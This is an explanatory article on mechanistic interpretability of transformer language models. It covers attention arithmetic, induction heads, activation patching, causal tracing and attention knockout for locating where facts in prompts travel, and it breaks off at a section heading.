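# How information moves between token positions in language models, and how facts in long prompts are stored, found and combined

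## How information can move between token positions

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation.

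A transformer computes a separate vector, a list of numbers, for each token and revises these vectors layer by layer, rather than keeping a single running summary of the text. It predicts the next token using only the vector at the last position. If page two of a prompt says that a meeting is on Thursday, and page forty ends by asking when the meeting is, information about Thursday has to get from the vectors on page two to the vector at the last position. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct a network's computation from its internal workings, studies how this happens.

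### The grid of positions and layers

A language model can be pictured as a grid with one column for each token position and one row for each layer. Each column starts with the token's embedding, a vector learned in training, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the final layer, a matrix turns the last column's residual stream into logits, a score for every token in the vocabulary, from which the model computes the probabilities for the next token.

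Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so what one layer contributes stays there until another layer cancels it. The stream also has a lot of room. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head typically works with 64 or 128. Elhage and colleagues prefer "residual stream" to the older word "embedding" partly because the vector at one position, such as a comma, often holds information about other tokens.

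Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, also known as the MLP. The MLP applies the same function to the vector at each position separately. It can add to the vector for "Paris" the fact that Paris is a capital, but it can't read the vectors at other positions. Attention moves information between positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. So if changing one token of a prompt changes the vector at some later position, at least one attention head carried the difference.

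A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, so without the mask, position 5 could copy its answer from position 6. On the grid, information therefore moves only up a column or to the right.

### What one attention head computes

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four learned matrices. Three of them produce a query, a key and a value at each position:

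$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The score of position $j$ for a reader at position $i$ is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the length $d_k$ of those vectors, with the mask written in as minus infinity:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \ \text{ if } j \le i, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ if } j > i.$$

A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head takes the weighted sum of the values:

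$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

The fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts $r_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to $x_i$. The layer scales the scores because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax towards putting nearly all its weight on one position, which leaves hardly any gradient for training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares attention to a memory searched by content, with keys as the addresses and values as the stored contents.

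This example uses the three tokens "Maria said she" and a head with $d_k = 4$, so the scaling divides by 2. The numbers are invented.

- Keys: $k_1 = (2,1,0,1)$, $k_2 = (0,1,1,1)$, $k_3 = (1,-1,0,-1)$.
- Values: $v_1 = (4,0)$, $v_2 = (0,4)$, $v_3 = (1,1)$.
- Queries: $q_2 = (0,0,2,0)$ and $q_3 = (2,1,0,1)$. The query at position 1 makes no difference, since that position can attend only to itself.

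At position 3 the dot products with the three keys are 6, 2 and 0, so the scores are 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the bottom row of the table.

| Reading position | Weight on "Maria" | Weight on "said" | Weight on "she" | Result $r_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "Maria" | 1 | masked | masked | (4, 0) |
| 2, "said" | 0.269 | 0.731 | masked | (1.08, 2.92) |
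| 3, "she" | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | (3.42, 0.50) |

The vector at "she" now contains mostly what the head took from "Maria".

In this calculation, the query-key (QK) part of the head determined where the attention went, and it depends only on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. The output-value (OV) part determined what moved, and depends only on $W_O W_V$. If "Elena" replaces "Maria", with the same key but the value $(1,3)$, the weights at "she" don't change, but the result becomes $(0.89, 3.03)$. If we instead keep the original values and change the key at position 1 so that its score drops from 3 to 0, the weights become 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The word "said" then receives five times as much attention as before, although neither its key nor the query has changed, because attention weights are shares of a fixed total. This makes the weights awkward to explain one position at a time.

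The split between the two parts can cause errors. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and promotes both "mind" and "bay". It must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the words the OV part promotes depend only on the word being attended to, "keep", and not on whether the head is attending from "in" or "at".

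A layer runs many heads in parallel and adds their outputs. The original transformer had eight per layer, each with 64 of the model's 512 dimensions.

### Routes that need more than one layer

All heads in a layer read the residual streams as they were at the start of that layer. If a head adds information at position 2 in layer 5, heads can move it to other positions from layer 6 onwards. A head can move information any distance in one step by attending directly to the position that holds it, but moving it through an intermediate position takes at least two layers.

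The best-known two-hop route is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a rule for completing patterns. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head predicts B when A appears again. The circuit requires two heads in different layers.

1. In the earlier layer, a "previous token head" at the position of B attends one place back and adds to B's residual stream the information that the preceding token was A.
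2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second A forms a query that matches keys meaning "preceded by A". It attends to B, and its OV part copies B towards the output.

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, a two-sentence prompt that first mentions visits to Aunt Sally and then breaks off just after a second "Aunt". They traced how the model came to continue it with "Sally". One set of attention heads marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" partly because of that mark. When the researchers suppressed the mark on the key side of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

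The first hop here moved a label that let a later head find the right place, and the name itself moved only once. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head alters a later head's keys. An earlier head can also alter the later head's queries (Q-composition) or its values (V-composition). V-composition relays the content itself from one position to a second, and from there to a third.

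*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a single layer can solve the task only if the number of heads, times the vector width, times the bits of precision, grows in proportion to the length of the input. In the proof, Alice holds a string of bits and Bob holds a number saying which bit he wants. They interleave their inputs into one sequence so that solving the induction task on it reveals Bob's bit. In a single layer, Alice's tokens affect the last position only through one average vector and one number for each head, however many bits she has. If the transformer solved the task, Alice could therefore send Bob only these quantities, and he could work out his bit. But no message shorter than her whole string can guarantee him the right bit, so the total number of bits in these quantities must grow with the length of her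 string. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed width are enough, and only the precision has to grow, with the logarithm of the input length.

The number of reasoning steps in a question is a poor guide to the number of layers needed to answer it, because a transformer can follow a chain of sixteen look-ups in six layers. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky studied a task in which the answer to one induction step becomes the starting point of the next, $k$ times over. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a; the previous a was followed by b, and the b before that one was followed by c, so two steps lead to c. They constructed a transformer that solves the $k$-step task in $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers. All positions find their one-step targets in parallel, then each looks up its target's target,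 which is two steps away, and each repeat doubles the number of steps covered. They also trained small models of two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens, and the results matched the formula, with four layers handling up to 4 steps, five up to 8, and six up to 16. These are toy tasks with a four-letter alphabet, and the proof that fewer layers are not enough rests on an unproven, though widely accepted, conjecture about parallel computing.

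Generating tokens is one way around the limit on depth. Each generated token becomes the input at a new position, so a result from the top layer becomes available to the bottom layer. Models use this when they write out their reasoning.

### Earlier tokens and the question

Because of the causal mask, later tokens in a prompt cannot change the keys and values of earlier ones. Software can therefore compute each token's keys and values once, store them in a key-value cache, and reuse them for every token the model generates. The mask also means that when a document comes before a question about it, the model processes the document's tokens at every layer without any influence from the question. The question can affect only what later positions take from the cache.

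Early tokens cannot attend to later ones, which one would expect to hurt performance, and there is some evidence that it does. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tests pasting the whole prompt in twice, so that tokens in the second copy can attend to all of the first. With Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models told not to reason, repetition won 47 of 70 tests and lost none. With reasoning switched on, the effect ranged from neutral to slightly positive. The result fits the idea that early tokens lack context they need, but it does not isolate that cause, because repetition also gives the model more positions to compute in and places the facts nearer to the end.

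Repeating a long document in full takes a lot of memory and computation. According to *PARTREP* (2026), full repetition doubles the cache and quadruples the attention computation while the model processes the prompt. The paper's method repeats only the tokens that are hardest to predict from their surroundings, and keeps most of the benefit with 59.4% of the cache that full repetition needs.

### How position enters the scores

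In the formulas above, the score between two tokens depends only on their vectors, not on how far apart they are. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding to account for position. Current models mostly use three arrangements, often combining more than one in the same model.

Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position before the dot product is taken. The dot product then depends on position only through the difference between the angles, and so on the distance between the tokens. Because the rotation happens inside the head, attention scores can reflect positional information that is not in the residual stream, as Kamath and colleagues point out. Anyone explaining a head from the residual stream alone will miss that information.

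Some layers have no positional encoding (NoPE), so their attention scores depend only on content. Order still has some effect, because the causal mask gives each position a different set of tokens to attend to, and earlier layers may have added positional information to the residual stream.

Sliding-window attention limits each position to the most recent tokens, such as the last 1,024. With that window, a fact 100,000 tokens back would need nearly a hundred such layers to reach the end of the prompt. Models therefore place unrestricted "global" layers between the windowed ones. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, list the designs of several open models. Gemma 3 has five windowed layers for every global one, and Command R7B has three, with windows of 4,096 tokens and no positional encoding in its global layers. In such models, only the global layers can carry a distant fact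 to the end in one step, which narrows the search for the heads responsible. Enouen and Galhotra also note that many recent open models are "linear hybrids", which replace some attention layers with mechanisms that need less compute. These mechanisms pass information along the sequence in a compressed running state, so softmax attention is not the only connection between positions in those models.

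### Needles and sinks

Researchers usually first test long-range retrieval with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hide one sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and ask the model about it. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used three sets of needles; one needle was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. They tested each set at ten depths in texts of twenty lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, for about 600 trials per model. They checked that the model could not answer from what it had learned in training, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt. The test is useful for studying information movement because the experimenter knows where the fact is, but it does not test whether the model can combine facts. Later test suites add harder versions in which the model must return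 several needles together or reject decoys.

Wu and colleagues found that in the trials where the model made up an answer, the heads that otherwise copied the needle, which they call retrieval heads, attended mostly to the first token of the prompt. This token is the standard example of an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention but contributes little. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) attributes the description of sinks to Xiao and colleagues and to Gu and colleagues.

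The softmax partly explains why heads would need such a resting place. The weights must sum to one, so a head that finds no match still has to attend to something. Elhage and colleagues saw this in their induction heads, which attended to the first token whenever the current token had not occurred before. The value vectors at these resting places are small, so attending to them moves little information. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 contributes 0.5. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector before plotting it, because a plot of the weights alone would make the first token look like the most important one in the prompt.

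### Two ways to reach an answer

Suppose a long prompt mentions, many pages apart, that Lena paid 4 euros for a ticket, 7 for lunch and 12 for a book, and then asks how much she spent in total. The model's architecture allows two quite different ways of combining these facts.

The last position might gather the raw details when the question is asked. Heads there would attend back to "4", "7" and "12", and later layers would add the numbers at that position. The copying heads that Wu and colleagues describe work this way, at least for a single fact.

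Alternatively, tokens in between might have combined the details beforehand. The full stop after the book could already hold a running total, or the information that all three sums belong to Lena, and the last position would need only that one vector. Researchers call a token with this role a summary token. Kamath and colleagues found something similar in a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The tokens of the option "1945" already carried a feature for "correct answer" before the model began its reply, and the heads at the end attended to it. In that prompt, though, the question came before the options. If it had come after them, the mask would have kept it from influencing those tokens, and any combining done in advance would have had to be useful for questions that had not yet appeared.

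An experiment can distinguish the routes by blocking the last position from attending to the three prices while leaving everything else unchanged. The model can then still produce 23 euros by the second route, but not by the first. A model may use both routes, for different facts or at different layers.

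## Finding the positions and layers that carry a fact

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose two prompts are identical except that a meeting is on Thursday in the first and Tuesday in the second. If copying a single vector from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Thursday", that vector carried information about the day. Researchers repeat the test at every token position and layer to map where the information is at each stage of the computation.

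An older technique, ablation, sets a vector to zero. This removes everything the vector held, including the language of the text and the prediction that a weekday comes next, so a wrong answer afterwards is weak evidence about the day itself. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching to ablation for this reason. They also list other names for patching, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis.

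### The procedure

In this example, the "clean" prompt is "The meeting is on Thursday. Lena has booked a room. The day of the meeting is". The "corrupted" prompt has "Tuesday" in place of "Thursday". All the numbers are invented.

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the fact under study and have the same number of tokens. If "the day after tomorrow" replaced "Thursday", every later word would shift, and a vector saved at one word would land on another.
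2. Choose a measure of the answer. Here it is the logit difference, the logit of "Thursday" minus the logit of "Tuesday".
3. Run the clean prompt and save the residual stream at every position and layer. The logit difference is 4.
4. Run the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is -2.
5. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one position and one layer replace the vector with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there. The logit difference is now 2.5.
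6. Repeat step 5 for every position and layer, and average the results over many pairs of prompts.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express each result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75.$$

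An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. The effect can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it pushes the answer the wrong way. The two prompts also need to produce clearly different answers, because dividing by a small gap turns small fluctuations into large effects.

For a model with 24 layers, part of the finished map might look like this:

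| Vector patched after | "on" | "Thursday" | Full stop after it | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 8 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Layer 14 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Layer 16 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Layer 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Some of these values follow from the experiment's design and would be the same in any model. The word "on" comes before the changed word, so the causal mask makes its vectors identical in both runs. Patching the embedding of "Thursday" turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the last position. The other values depend on the model, and they show that most of the effect here passes from "Thursday" to the last position between layers 8 and 16.

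The effect measures what later layers use, so it can be low even when a vector still contains the fact. At layer 16, the vector at "Thursday" probably still encodes the day, since layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. Its effect has dropped to 0.20 because few heads above that layer still read the day from there.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the whole residual stream, as here, then patching the outputs of single MLPs and attention heads once the rough location is clear. Even the first step takes one patched run per token per layer. If each word is one token, the example has 18 tokens and needs 432 runs for 24 layers. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would need 240,000, so researchers use gradient approximations for long prompts.

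### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues applied the idea, which they called causal tracing, to facts the model had learned in training rather than from the prompt. For instance, the model should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their work built on a 2020 study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) completes correctly. The experiment added random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle") instead of using a second prompt. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. It lowered the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%, which the paper reports as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The experiment then restored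 one clean vector at a time and measured how much of the lost probability each one recovered.

Restoring vectors had large effects in two places on the map. One was the last position in the late layers, which the researchers call unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject in early-to-middle layers. Restoring only that token's vector at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

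Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately to see which were responsible. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention, while attention mattered more at the last position. They also restored a vector at the subject while keeping the MLP outputs there corrupted. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. They explain these results by proposing that middle-layer MLPs look up what the model knows about the subject, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position.

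The maps of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) look similar, but some names don't follow the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows" rather than the end of the name, and the model's answer about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric does not depend on "Electric". A fact that appears in the prompt doesn't need this look-up, so these results don't imply that middle-layer MLPs hold it.

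### Noise or a counterfactual prompt

The early site is much less prominent when researchers corrupt the prompt by changing the subject (for example, replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum") instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods by repeating the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effects at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out when they changed the subject. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

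They suspect that noise, besides hiding the subject, disturbs the model's normal mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike anything it saw in training. They tested this on a circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In normal runs, the heads that copy the answer gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When "Mary" replaced the second "John", which makes "John" the right answer, these heads behaved as usual with the two names' roles reversed. When noise replaced the second "John", they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that steer the copying heads then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference after noise, compared with 1.04 after the name change.

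This is good evidence that noise can break a mechanism, but it does not show that every noise-based map is an artefact. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend using counterfactual prompts wherever possible, and noise only when no suitable replacement of the same length exists.

Researchers can also choose what to trace by choosing the counterfactual prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with an Italian version would reveal where the model represents the language, while comparing it with "The Louvre is in" would reveal where the model handles the landmark. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would reveal where it determines which property to recall. Comparing two prompts that differ only in which person goes with which object would trace the binding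 between person and object. These comparisons cannot find components that represent what the prompts have in common, even if the answer depends on them. For example, comparing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden cannot find components that represent "political leader".

Small differences in which words are changed can greatly affect which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching missed most of the three main heads that copy the answer, but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first two names instead.

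### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured probability, which can exaggerate some effects and hide others. Adding 2 to the logit of the right answer multiplies its odds by 7.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 88% but a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%. The logit difference rises by 2 in both cases, but the change in probability looks decisive or negligible depending on what the rest of the network has already done.

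The claim that factual recall happens at the last subject token also depends partly on the choice of corruption method and metric. Zhang and Nanda compared the summed effect of the MLPs at the last subject token with that at the middle subject tokens. With counterfactual prompts, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect.

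A probability metric can also miss heads that work against the right answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. In the "John and Mary" task, patching one of these heads should lower the right answer's probability. But that probability was already 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The probability metric missed one of the two known heads of this kind, while logit difference found both.

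Logit difference compares two tokens, so it can rise just because the wrong answer's logit fell. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Thursday" a logit of 10 and "Tuesday" 12. A patch that merely damages the model might lower both to 9. The difference then goes from -2 to 0, which counts as an effect of 0.33 even though the patch gave the model no information about Thursday. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They also advise against using accuracy to explore a model, because it doesn't reflect contributions too small to change the top answer and can attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to change it.

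Patching several layers at once can also inflate a peak. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of layers all at once to the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. At its peak, the joint effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum, and 75% higher in one of the settings that Meng and colleagues had used. Several layers may have an effect together that none has alone, so such a peak is evidence about the whole window, not about the layer at its centre.

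### Restoring or destroying

The patches described so far restore clean information to a corrupted run, which tests whether a vector is enough to bring back the answer. We can also put a corrupted vector into a clean run to test whether the answer needs the original vector. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric.

When an answer needs several facts together, restoring can miss all of them. Suppose Lena spent 4, 7 and 12 euros in the clean prompt, 23 in total, and 5, 10 and 10 in the corrupted one, 25 in total. Restoring only the 4 should change the model's answer to 24, only the 7 to 22, and only the 12 to 27. If we compare only the answers 23 and 25, each patch may appear to do nothing. Destroying is the better test here because replacing any one of the three prices in the clean run makes 23 wrong.

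Destroying fails in the opposite case, when either of two mentions of a fact is enough. If the prompt gives the day of the meeting twice, destroying one mention leaves the other intact, so neither appears important. Restoring them one at a time would identify both.

An unchanged answer is therefore ambiguous. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, takes it as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That conclusion would be wrong for each of the three prices in the example.

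When researchers disable an attention head, "backup" heads that were not doing the task before sometimes take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so the disabled head appeared to contribute less than a third of what it normally does.

A successful restoration also has limits, because the restored vector includes the results of every earlier layer's processing of the clean prompt. Restoring the vector at the last position, just before the end of the network, brings back the answer almost completely but doesn't show where in the prompt it came from. To check a complete explanation, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupting everything outside the proposed circuit at once, on a wide range of prompts, and seeing whether the model still answers correctly.

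### Whether the map shows where a model stores a fact

Meng and colleagues inferred from the map that middle-layer MLPs store facts. If so, changing the weights of those MLPs should change the facts. Their editing method, ROME, alters one weight matrix in one MLP so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. The method worked well, which they took as support for their claim.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing predicts which layers are best to edit. If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each at nine layers, and measured how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, ROME's default layer for edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit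 success was slightly negative (-0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which may have left little variation for causal tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. In these experiments the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came on an artificial task built to resemble causal tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer to a noised prompt.

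In their view, causal tracing does show which vectors carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, but which weights to change to alter the fact is a different question. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer may override what other layers have contributed. They tested only two models, neither larger than 6 billion parameters, on short English prompts, but within that range the evidence against using causal tracing to choose a layer for editing is strong.

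The dispute less directly affects a fact that appears only in the prompt, because that fact is not in the weights. It can only be stored in vectors, which patching tests directly. But changing the answer by intervening at a certain place still does not prove that the model normally gets the fact from there.

### Patching the question

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, used prompts that differ in two ways at once, in the text and in the question about it. Suppose the first prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. The second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the name of the main character. They copied the vector at the last position from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. Three answers are then informative:

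- "Bob" means that the patch made no difference.
- "Valencia" means that the vector already contained the finished answer to the first prompt.
- "Paris" means that the vector contained the first prompt's question, and that later layers answered it from the second prompt's story.

In Pythia-2.8b, patching produced all three outcomes, depending on the layer. Patches before layer 13 had no effect. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model give the "Paris" kind of answer as accurately as it answers ordinary questions, an outcome Variengien and Winsor call request-patching. Patches after layer 27 made it give the "Valencia" kind, with over 80% of the usual probability. So at the last position, middle layers hold the request, and later layers use it to retrieve the answer from the text.

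The experiment covered 18 open models, from a GPT-2 with 125 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion, and 15 tasks, including questions about stories, translation, factual recall, variable binding, abstract patterns and computer code. The analysis included only the 106 combinations of model and task with accuracy above 70%. In 98 of them, request-patching reached at least 70% of the normal probability of the right answer. It also worked between prompts with the question before the story and prompts with the question after it, so the patched vector seems to represent what the question means and not just its wording.

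The clearest exception was the abstract pattern task, where the model has to continue a random string it has seen before and large models showed no request-patching. Variengien and Winsor suggest that the two steps don't separate because the task is so simple and large models are so wide, but they did not test this.

The neat division between layers also disappears at the level of single components. In Pythia-2.8b, the components that contributed most to the answer overlapped by only 18% on average from one prompt to another. Repeated measurements of the same prompt overlapped by 73% or more, so measurement noise explains little of the difference. For example, one head helped retrieve the city only if the city was Cusco.

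The request also does more than determine where the model attends. In one test, Variengien and Winsor patched questions about a character's name into prompts that asked for the season, and the model gave the name with a probability of 0.69. When they copied only the attention patterns from prompts that asked for the name, the probability was 0.14. They suspect that late MLPs suppressed the name because it did not fit the question still present at the last position.

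They also used the method to counter misleading text in the prompt. One distractor, a repeated Russian sentence naming another city, reduced Pythia-12b's accuracy to 15.5%. Patching in the request from a single hand-checked prompt raised it to 97.5%. The model could therefore still find the right city in the story, and the distractor had mostly damaged the request.

### Routes and second copies

Request-patching shows when the answer reaches the last position, but not which positions it came from, a limit shared by patching maps in general. In the table for the meeting, restoring "Thursday" after layer 8 has an effect of 0.92, but this includes every route by which later layers use that vector. A head at the last position may have read the day directly, or an intermediate token may have relayed it. The low values at the full stop don't rule out a relay, because several intermediate tokens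 might each hold part of the information, and restoring only one of them would then have little effect.

The same ambiguity exists between components. If patching head A and patching head B both change the answer, A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B strengthens or weakens its signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching can tell them apart because it sends A's changed output to only one chosen component, while everything else receives A's original output.

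A strong effect at one position also doesn't rule out a second copy of the fact. To look for one, a researcher can patch over two candidate copies separately and then together. If the logit difference stays near 4 after either patch alone but falls to -1.5 after both, either copy is sufficient by itself. This result doesn't show which copy the last position normally uses. Attention knockout tests that directly by blocking attention from one position to another.

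## Finding the connections between positions that matter

In attention knockout, researchers block one position from attending to another and measure how much worse the model's answer gets. If the answer depends on information passing directly between the two positions, the block should make it worse.

### Blocking one connection

A researcher might give a model the prompt "The meeting is on Thursday. Lena has booked a room. The day of the meeting is" and ask whether the last position reads the day directly from "Thursday". The numbers below are invented.

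1. Choose a source position, where the information comes from ("Thursday"), and a target position, where it should arrive (the last position). Some papers use these two words the other way round.
2. Run the model normally and record the probability of the right answer, here 0.60.
3. Choose a window of neighbouring layers, such as 12 to 16. In every head of those layers, set the target's attention score for the source to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens.
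4. Run the model again. The probability is now 0.24, a relative change of (0.24 − 0.60) / 0.60, or −60%.
5. Slide the window up by one layer and repeat until it has covered the whole model, then average over many prompts.

The last position reads the day from "Thursday" mainly in the layers where the drop is largest. Testing every pair of positions this way would take 3,420 runs. The 18-token prompt has 171 pairs, counting each position with itself, and a five-layer window fits into a 24-layer model in 20 places. Researchers therefore often block whole groups of source positions and keep the last position as the only target.

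A window of layers is necessary because if only one layer is blocked, the layers around it can still carry the same information. But a wide window locates the connection less precisely and can remove so much that the model fails for other reasons.

If the probability doesn't drop, the last position may still depend on "Thursday" indirectly. An early layer could have copied the day to the full stop's position, and a later layer could have copied it from there to the last position. To test for this, the researcher would also have to block the last position from attending to the full stop.

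### Before or after the softmax

Minus infinity in step 3 makes the blocked weight zero, and the softmax then shares out the full weight of one among the remaining positions. The alternative is to let the softmax finish and then set the weight to zero, which leaves the other weights as they were. The two versions can have very different effects, as the earlier example of "Maria said she" shows when "she" can no longer attend to "Maria":

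| Version | Weight on "Maria" | Weight on "said" | Weight on "she" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | (3.42, 0.50) |
| Blocked before the softmax | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | (0.27, 3.19) |
| Zeroed after the softmax | 0 | 0.114 | 0.042 | (0.04, 0.50) |

Both methods do more than delete information. Blocking the connection before the softmax keeps the head's output at about its normal length, but "said" then contributes more than six times as much as before. Zeroing the weight after the softmax doesn't increase any other contribution, but it shrinks the output to about a seventh of its usual length, and later layers may rarely have received such short outputs in training.

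Blocking a position before the softmax may do less harm if the head has an attention sink, because most of the freed weight can go to the sink, which contributes little. If the blocked position is the sink, the freed weight has to go to positions with real content, and the answer may get worse even though the sink held no information needed for it.

### The relation arrives before the subject

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used attention knockout to study how models recall facts from training. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. They tested each model only on prompts it answered correctly: 1,209 for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and 1,199 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters,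 28 layers). They blocked attention before the softmax, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J.

Preventing the last position from reading the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Preventing it from reading the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. So the last position first receives information about the question, and then about the subject. This order fits the request-patching results, in which the last position held the question in middle layers and later layers produced the answer. The subject's information arrived in the same layers whether the subject came at the start of the prompt or later.

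Part of the 60% drop is probably an artefact, because the subject comes first in many prompts and blocking the first position did substantial damage whatever token stood there. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest drop for the subject was 40%. Blocking the relation words in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J then caused a drop of less than 5%, compared with about 20% before. The two peaks remained, so this effect changes the size of the drops but not their order.

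The pattern held for windows of 1 to 21 layers, except that blocking the relation words in a single layer of GPT-2 had no noticeable effect, perhaps because several layers carry that information.

A further test examined which part of the subject the last position reads. The prediction usually stayed the same when that position could attend only to the subject's last token, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when the position could attend only to an earlier subject token.

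### What the subject's last token holds

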